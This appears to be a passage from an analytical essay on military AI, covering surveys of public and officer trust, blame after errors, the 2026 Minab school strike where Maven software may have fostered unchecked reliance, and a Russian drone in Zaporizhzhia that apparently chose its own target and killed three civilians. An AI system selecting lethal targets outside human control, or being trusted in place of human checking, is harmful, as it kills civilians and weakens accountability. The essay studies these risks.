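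People's general view of AI best predicted their support for military AI. Each extra point on a scale of AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point on a scale of willingness to use military force. A moral objection to machines that kill was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses, but it predicted lower ratings for the fully autonomous system.

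If this pattern holds after an accident, the damage to public support may be fairly narrow. State A's public might turn against boats that fire on their own but still accept AI that reads satellite images. Opinion of the boats might also depend partly on people's experience with chatbots at work, which an accident at sea would not change. But the survey measured opinions only once, so it can show which opinions go together but not what would change them.

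### What should happen after a visible error?

If people support a weapon because they expect it to be accurate, a visible error should reduce their support and a good record should restore it. The experiments provide better evidence that a good record restores support than that an error reduces it. In the 2023 experiment, whenever participants read about the drones' relative risks, the autonomous drone was at least as accurate as the piloted one. Horowitz also had no version in which the autonomous weapon was worse.

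The effect of an accident also depends on how much support there was beforehand. If only 7% of people prefer an autonomous drone, an error can reduce that share by at most seven percentage points. The ratings in the nine-country survey could fall further. An accident might therefore do the most political damage in a country where people already trusted the weapon.

How far support falls should depend on the weapon's record. If a weapon has hit the wrong target twice in 200 attacks, an error in the next attack raises its error rate from 1% to about 1.5%. But if a new weapon makes its first error in its fifth attack, its rate jumps from zero to 20%. It would then need another 95 attacks without an error to bring the rate down to 1%, and its government might not allow that many.

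People may also react more strongly to machine errors than the error rates justify. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite psychological research in which people forgave human errors more readily than machine errors and were less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing one fail. An accident could therefore reduce support for an autonomous boat more than the same accident would for a crewed one, even if the autonomous boat had the better record.

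A good record may not win everyone back either. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, used two large American surveys to distinguish people who object to autonomous weapons in themselves from people who object to their possible effects. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on results, especially on whether the weapons protected civilians. Accuracy should matter most to people who judge the weapons by results. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found similar evidence in civilian life, where most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companions and AI in legal work disregarded the possible risks and benefits.

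A weapon can also carry a stigma that its effectiveness and the civilian deaths it causes do not explain. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans to judge military strikes that varied in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon. Civilian deaths mattered most. But when the other details were the same, people still preferred cyberattacks and conventional weapons to cluster munitions, and cluster munitions to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They often supported a strike with a weapon they preferred even when the alternative would work better or kill fewer civilians. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons. If a terrible accident gave them a similar stigma, better software might do little to remove it.

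Fear of falling behind, by contrast, increases support. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) reports a survey of 2,500 Americans in which people became more supportive of autonomous weapons after reading that rivals or allies were already developing them. After an accident, A's government could point to B's programme and perhaps recover some of the support it had lost. But reading about foreign competition did not change people's support for international cooperation to limit such weapons, so the public might want both the boats and an agreement on how to use them.

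### Who gets the blame?

In most of these experiments, the scenario ends before the weapon fires. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's 2022 study began with strikes that had already killed civilians. It examined how a weapon's autonomy affects whether people approve of such a strike, how ethical they consider it and whom they blame, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments*.

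*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The more autonomous the system was, the less people blamed its military operator for a mistake that killed civilians. They also felt less of what the researchers call interpersonal trust, the kind people usually place in one another, but their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

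That last result is hard to reconcile with the responses of the 300 Americans who thought an autonomous drone much more likely to hit the wrong target. One possible explanation is that those 300 people rated the two drones side by side, which may have made the difference seem larger. If so, the public's belief that autonomous weapons are inaccurate may be weaker than the 2023 experiment suggests.

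The *Vincennes* crew took blame in 1988 that might otherwise have fallen on Aegis, but the operators of an autonomous weapon might not do the same. If people blame operators less, they may blame commanders, the manufacturer or the government more, or they may blame the weapon itself. Where the blame fell would affect whether the public lost confidence in the navy, withdrew support for its boats, or both.

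### Would the other side be less forgiving?

How a rival reacts depends more on the opinions of its officials and advisers than on those of its general public. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave American national security experts a scenario in which an accident with a rival's weapon killed US troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon used AI than if only humans operated it.

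This is some of the most direct evidence for the scenario, because it suggests that a state might want to retaliate even if it accepted that the attack was an accident. Britain came close to war over the Dogger Bank shooting without believing it was planned. B's advisers might likewise believe A's explanation and still hold A responsible for sending out boats that could kill by mistake. But the experts were judging a written story, and they could think retaliation more justified without recommending a missile strike.

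In the same research, the experts were also less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. That caution can help only if decision-makers know that AI was involved, and the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese cargo ship in 2026 apparently did not.

The number of deaths may also affect whether people believe an attack was an accident. Allison, Herzog and Sukin cite a 2023 study in which Americans tended to think that when a strike killed many civilians, the deaths were intended. If people judge attacks on warships the same way, B would have one more reason to see the loss of five ships as deliberate.

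### Soldiers' trust

Armed forces can keep using a weapon that the public dislikes, but this will be harder if their own officers do not trust it. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine randomly varied descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a war with a major rival and rated how much they would trust it.

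Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that officers trusted the technology more if it was precise, did not kill, had human supervision and kept civilian deaths low. They also trusted it more if it protected their own forces, helped the mission succeed or was subject to international oversight. Trust fell sharply when it carried out lethal attacks on its own. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for any strike system with no human to hold accountable. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, found much the same for AI used in strategic decisions.

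In these studies, trust means being willing to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. An officer could therefore lose trust in a boat after an accident without thinking it immoral to use. Precision was important to officers, which suggests that a visible error would matter to them too, though they were again reading descriptions and had not seen a system fail.

Younger people may react differently. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 students training to become officers at American universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept technology that misidentified targets if it helped the mission succeed. In the automation bias experiment, however, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did. These results seem to conflict, but cadets can be good at spotting wrong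 advice and still accept a weapon that sometimes misidentifies targets. The two groups also came from different training programmes.

Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors from relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The same run of successes that restored public support for A's boats could therefore also make the officers supervising them less likely to notice the next mistake.

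### Do leaders have to listen?

Public opinion can influence decisions about weapons and force. Allison, Herzog and Sukin summarise experiments in which senior politicians changed their views after seeing polls, and in which public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. In an Oxford thesis on emerging technology and national security, Singer (2024) argues that public opinion has shaped many important decisions, including the American effort to land on the moon.

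But leaders also shape public opinion, as Horowitz argued in his reply to Carpenter. Despite a general dislike of cluster munitions, more Democrats supported than opposed the Biden administration's decision to send them to Ukraine, while most Republicans opposed it. After an accident with an autonomous boat, many people might similarly take their view from the party they already support.

Public pressure could also differ between the two countries. A's voters might want their navy to withdraw the boats, while B's voters might want revenge for nine dead sailors. Surveys about support for a country's own weapons give some evidence about A's voters but very little about B's.

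### A study that could settle the question

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch call for research that follows opinion over time. None of the experiments described here followed the same people through a real incident. Reactions to real deaths, such as those in Minab and Zaporizhzhia in 2026, are a different kind of evidence because no researcher randomly assigned people to hear about them.

A better study would start before an accident happened. Researchers would recruit large groups in several countries and interview the same people every few months. They would ask separately about support for autonomous weapons, confidence in the armed forces and belief in what the government says about military incidents. They would also ask about crewed weapons, to check whether an accident had changed opinion of autonomous weapons in particular or of the military in general.

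Interviewing the same people before and after an accident makes small changes in support easier to detect. Suppose an accident turns 10% of people against a weapon and 5% in favour of it, so support falls by five percentage points. If researchers interviewed the same 2,000 people both times, the margin of error on that fall would be about 1.7 points. If they interviewed two separate samples of 2,000 and support was around 40%, it would be about 3 points, and they could not tell who had changed their minds.

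Once an accident occurred, the researchers would interview everyone again within days. They could give randomly chosen groups different accurate facts, such as the weapon's full record or the error rate of crewed weapons doing the same job. This would test whether a good record restores support after people have seen the weapon fail. The researchers would also ask people in the country that suffered the attack whether they believed it was an accident and whether they wanted retaliation. The interviews should continue for at least a year, because public reactions can be slow, as they were after the sheep deaths in Utah.

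With only one accident to study, the researchers still couldn't be sure whether people had reacted to the machine or to the particular victims. They would also need to follow the same groups through a comparable accident with a crewed weapon.

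## Civilian deaths in Minab and Zaporizhzhia in 2026, and what governments did

On 28 February 2026, an American missile strike killed more than 150 people at a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. On 6 July, a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. News reports linked both attacks to AI, but only the Russian drone appears to have been an autonomous weapon. In Minab, American officers had approved the school building as a target because they thought it was part of a military base.

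### The dead in Minab

The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April. The prosecutor counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Many reports call it a girls' school, but 73 of the dead pupils were boys.

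Amnesty International also put the toll at 156, including 120 children, so it may have used the prosecutor's figures. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites independent investigators who counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave higher numbers, which Western outlets repeated inconsistently. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (Cohen) gives 168 children and 14 adults, while Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives 168 people in all. The later counts of 156 and 157 are probably more accurate. But there was still no complete list of the dead four months after the strike, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by WSB.

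### What the American government admitted

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment also indicated that the United States was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly alleged on 10 March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. The next day, the press learned that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation was starting.

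The investigator, a general from outside Central Command, submitted his findings to Central Command in April, and the command kept them. According to Cohen, the Pentagon had also not ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that only a handful of officers could see the interviews, even though they might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. But a US official told Cohen that the investigation had replaced the third stage and needed more time because the mistakes went back years.

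Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Donald Trump said a month later, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but also suggested that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school was the missile's intended point of impact, according to Gulf News. The White House said that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had accomplished nothing for human rights, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The finding about the point of impact is compatible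 with a mistake, because the planners could have been wrong about what the building was.

For the same reason, Minab was closer to the case in which A's boat works properly but A has sent it after the wrong ship because of false intelligence. Somebody meant to attack that building, so the attack was not an unintended engagement in the sense of the patrol boat case.

### What AI did and what people did

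The original mistake predated the software. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but satellite images showed a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The school also had its own website. In 2019 an American analyst recorded some of the changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

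Planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets after talks with Iran collapsed, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence and can suggest and rank targets. Maven uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Nobody has published evidence that software decided to attack the school, and it is unclear whether Maven suggested the school as a target or only processed a target already on the list.

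Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since comparing old and new images, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was among the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

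Both accounts could be right. People created the incorrect record, and others may have failed to check it because they thought a machine was doing so. That would be a form of automation bias even if Maven never gave a false answer. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know than Albergotti's, but they were anonymous and the report they described was still secret.

CNN's sources said the targeting databases carried warnings that some records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved the strikes anyway for "expediency". But officials who spoke to Bloomberg described high confidence in the site's military label at every stage. Perhaps the commanders saw the warnings as routine, because a note that a record needs review does not show that the building is now a school. If CNN's sources are right, a better warning system might have made little difference to commanders in a hurry.

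Intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target in Minab and agreed to it, but they started from the same wrong label. Their agreement was weak evidence that the label was right, as it was when two Patriot batteries reported the same non-existent missile in 2003. Central Command's civilian-harm team might have provided a more independent check, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site.

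The military responded by using more AI. Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded AI checks, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is partly sensible because the signs of a school were easy for a person or software to find. But the new tools could encourage staff to assume again that the software has done the checking.

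### The reaction to Minab

Many people suspected from the start that AI was involved. Just before the war, the Pentagon and Anthropic had begun a public dispute over military uses of Claude. Within two weeks of the strike, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon, according to Air Force Times. The House members asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

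Later the complaints in Congress were mostly about secrecy. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, and more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth again on 8 October. A week later, sources told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would have required the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft had similar language.

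Most of these critics were Democrats, who had political reasons to attack a Republican administration. Thomas Massie, a Republican, was an exception. In September he introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, and one of its articles linked the strike to the dismantling of civilian protections.

Politicians' letters are poor evidence of what voters think, and there seems to be no published poll that isolates the effect of Minab on American opinion. The strike damaged trust in the government's account among the people who pressed for the report, but there is much less evidence of a revolt against AI targeting. Congress was seeking information about the strike, and the proposals in the defence bill would not have stopped the military from using Maven.

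Minab is also weak evidence about accidental escalation. The United States was attacking more than 1,000 targets in Iran that day, so the two countries were already at war, and nobody can separate Iran's response to the deaths at the school from its response to the rest of the war.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July, Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones at a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. As one approached, its software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. This account comes from a New York Times investigation summarised in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The drone failed to get round a building near the station, hit the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two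 men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators gave several reasons for thinking that no pilot was in control:

- **No radio link.** The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of the group was transmitting.
- **An onboard computer.** Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that can run image-recognition software. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, according to The Insider, and denied selling it in Russia.
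- **Stored terrain images.** The drone could compare these with the view from its camera to stay on course.
- **Target categories.** The module was not encrypted, so the specialists could examine code that showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

The first three points are not enough by themselves. A drone without an antenna could fly to fixed coordinates and explode, and terrain images are for navigation. The code is much stronger evidence because it concerns the choice of a target.

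All of this evidence came from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode, and that the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article. The experts said they had examined that wreckage too. The case that the drone was autonomous is still fairly strong, since Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. But no outside body has published the code or its own analysis.

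### Did the software choose the target?

Arguably, the operators chose the target when they sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and the software only picked the exact point of impact. Russia and Ukraine already widely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and marks a target on a video feed, and the software then steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the link.

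The Zaporizhzhia drone's operators did not see or mark the tanks, and they could not have called off the attack if a bus had stopped nearby. The drone fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon. It also largely fits the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition, in which the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The operators knew roughly where the drone would attack, so they had more control than if they had sent it to search the whole city.

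It is less clear that autonomy caused the deaths. The drone hit a wall because it could not get round a building, and a human pilot with a poor video link might have done the same. If the drone had reached the propane tanks, the explosion might have killed as many people. As far as anyone knows, the software did not mistake civilians for a military target. Russia's decision to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city explains most of what happened.

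### The first case of its kind?

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone that used fully autonomous targeting. Her claim covers only documented civilian deaths and only Russian drones. The Slovenian outlet 24ur, in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, repeated a broader claim from the Austrian newspaper Krone that this was the first documented case in the world of a fully autonomous AI attack killing civilians. That might be true, but Bondar did not claim it.

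In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces of the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar had come under attack in 2020 from drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to an operator. Many news reports treated this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in the attack or killed anybody. The manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack.

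The drone swarm that reportedly killed soldiers near Bakhmut is another candidate. Kot's *Такого нападу на Україну ще ніколи не було* also mentions, in a single line, an earlier report that Ukrainian AI had killed Russian soldiers by itself for the first time. Ukraine has acknowledged testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, but nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

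Outsiders often cannot tell such cases apart because the evidence is inside the weapon. A drone with last-mile autonomy can have the same body, camera and computer as one that chooses its own target. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that some drones did not explode and that the makers had not encrypted the modules, and the next version may be harder to analyze.

### Why there was no visible escalation

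The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia are the closest real example of an autonomous weapon killing civilians, but they caused no crisis distinguishable from the rest of the war. The simplest explanation is that Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a large-scale war since 2022. Ukraine did not have to decide whether to start one over these deaths, and it was already striking back with the weapons it had.

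The drone attack was also deliberate, and Ukraine was right to treat it as Russia's. The second step of the scenario requires the victim to mistake an error for an ordered attack, but Russia had ordered this one. Even if Ukraine had been mistaken about who or what selected the propane tanks, it would still have been right about Russia's intentions.

The software's role became widely known only on 24 August, seven weeks after the attack. Air-defence commanders first suspected autonomy because of the missing antennas and the Nvidia modules, and forensic work then supported their suspicion, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. By then, the deaths were no longer news in a city that Russian drones were attacking in waves.

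A delay like this might be dangerous in a tense peace, even if it might be harmless in a long war. In the patrol boat case, B would not have seven weeks to find out how A's weapon had chosen its target, and it would have no wreckage to examine because the boat that fired would still be afloat and in A's possession.

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are therefore weak evidence against the scenario, because the conditions for its second and third steps were missing. They do count against the simpler idea that the first well-documented killing of civilians by such a weapon would by itself shock governments into suddenly changing policy.

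The attack's effect on public trust is even harder to judge. Ukrainians already had little confidence in Russia's armed forces, so the attack could not have reduced it much. It could have reduced support for Ukraine's own autonomous weapons, but no poll seems to have measured this, and the government went on developing them. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, though it added that a human makes the decision to use the technology. People in Zaporizhzhia hung sloping plastic sheets over gas tanks so that a drone's software would not recognise the shape.

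### The Geneva conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November. The convention is a UN-hosted agreement that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious, and governments had been discussing autonomous weapons under it for more than a decade. The parties gave experts two years to develop an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding.

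This fell between the main positions. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia had also resisted binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so either country could have blocked a stronger mandate. The treaty's supporters obtained a deadline and a text to work towards, but in 2028 its opponents can still refuse almost everything they conceded.

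The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the laws of war, has called for binding rules since 2021. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and on those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets, duration, area of operation and use near civilians. The second ban might not have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, because it was trained to look for propane tanks rather than people. The limits would have covered it, because its operators sent it into a city. But the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilian objects, and a government that ignores those rules may ignore new ones too.

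There is no good evidence that the three deaths led to the Geneva decision, although the news broke days before the expert group agreed its characterization of autonomous weapons in early September. The group had circulated a draft in December 2025, seven months before the attack, and the review conference was already scheduled. Delegates may well have mentioned the drone, but that would not show that any government had changed its position. The attack also lacked one feature of a focusing event, because Ukrainian officials knew about the software well before the public did.

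Treaty inspectors would face the same problem as the investigators. If a treaty allowed last-mile autonomy but banned drones that choose their own targets, inspectors could often prove a violation only from software in the wreckage. Export controls would not help much at present, because neither of the two main international regimes, one for missiles and one for conventional arms and dual-use goods, covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.

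### Governments keep buying

Armed forces were expanding their programmes while diplomats arranged two more years of talks. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. According to DefenseScoop, an internal memo of 30 November sets a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the Geneva experts are due to finish.

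In June, the US Air Force ordered two competing uncrewed jets into production to fly alongside crewed fighters. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade, at around $30 million each. The jets' software is separate from the aircraft, so the Air Force can load new tactics without changing anything an outsider could see. In January, Chinese state television showed a single soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones. A military researcher said the drones could replan their routes when jammed.

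A US presidential memorandum of 5 June also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and required a review every year after that. The memorandum came a month before the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, so they cannot have caused it.

The pressure to buy is easiest to see in Ukraine. A Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, sells a module that lets a drone keep its lock on a target after it loses its radio link. The company says this adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone and makes it two to five times as likely to hit. On those figures, the cost of each hit falls to between

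1.1 ÷ 5 = 0.22 and 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6

of what it was before, a saving of 40% to 78%. A seller's figures may be too generous, and this module follows a target that a person has already chosen. But jamming gives both armies a reason to take the next step as well, because a drone that finds its own target needs no link for the enemy to cut. A government that gave up such drones after an accident would lose that advantage on the first day, while its enemy kept it.
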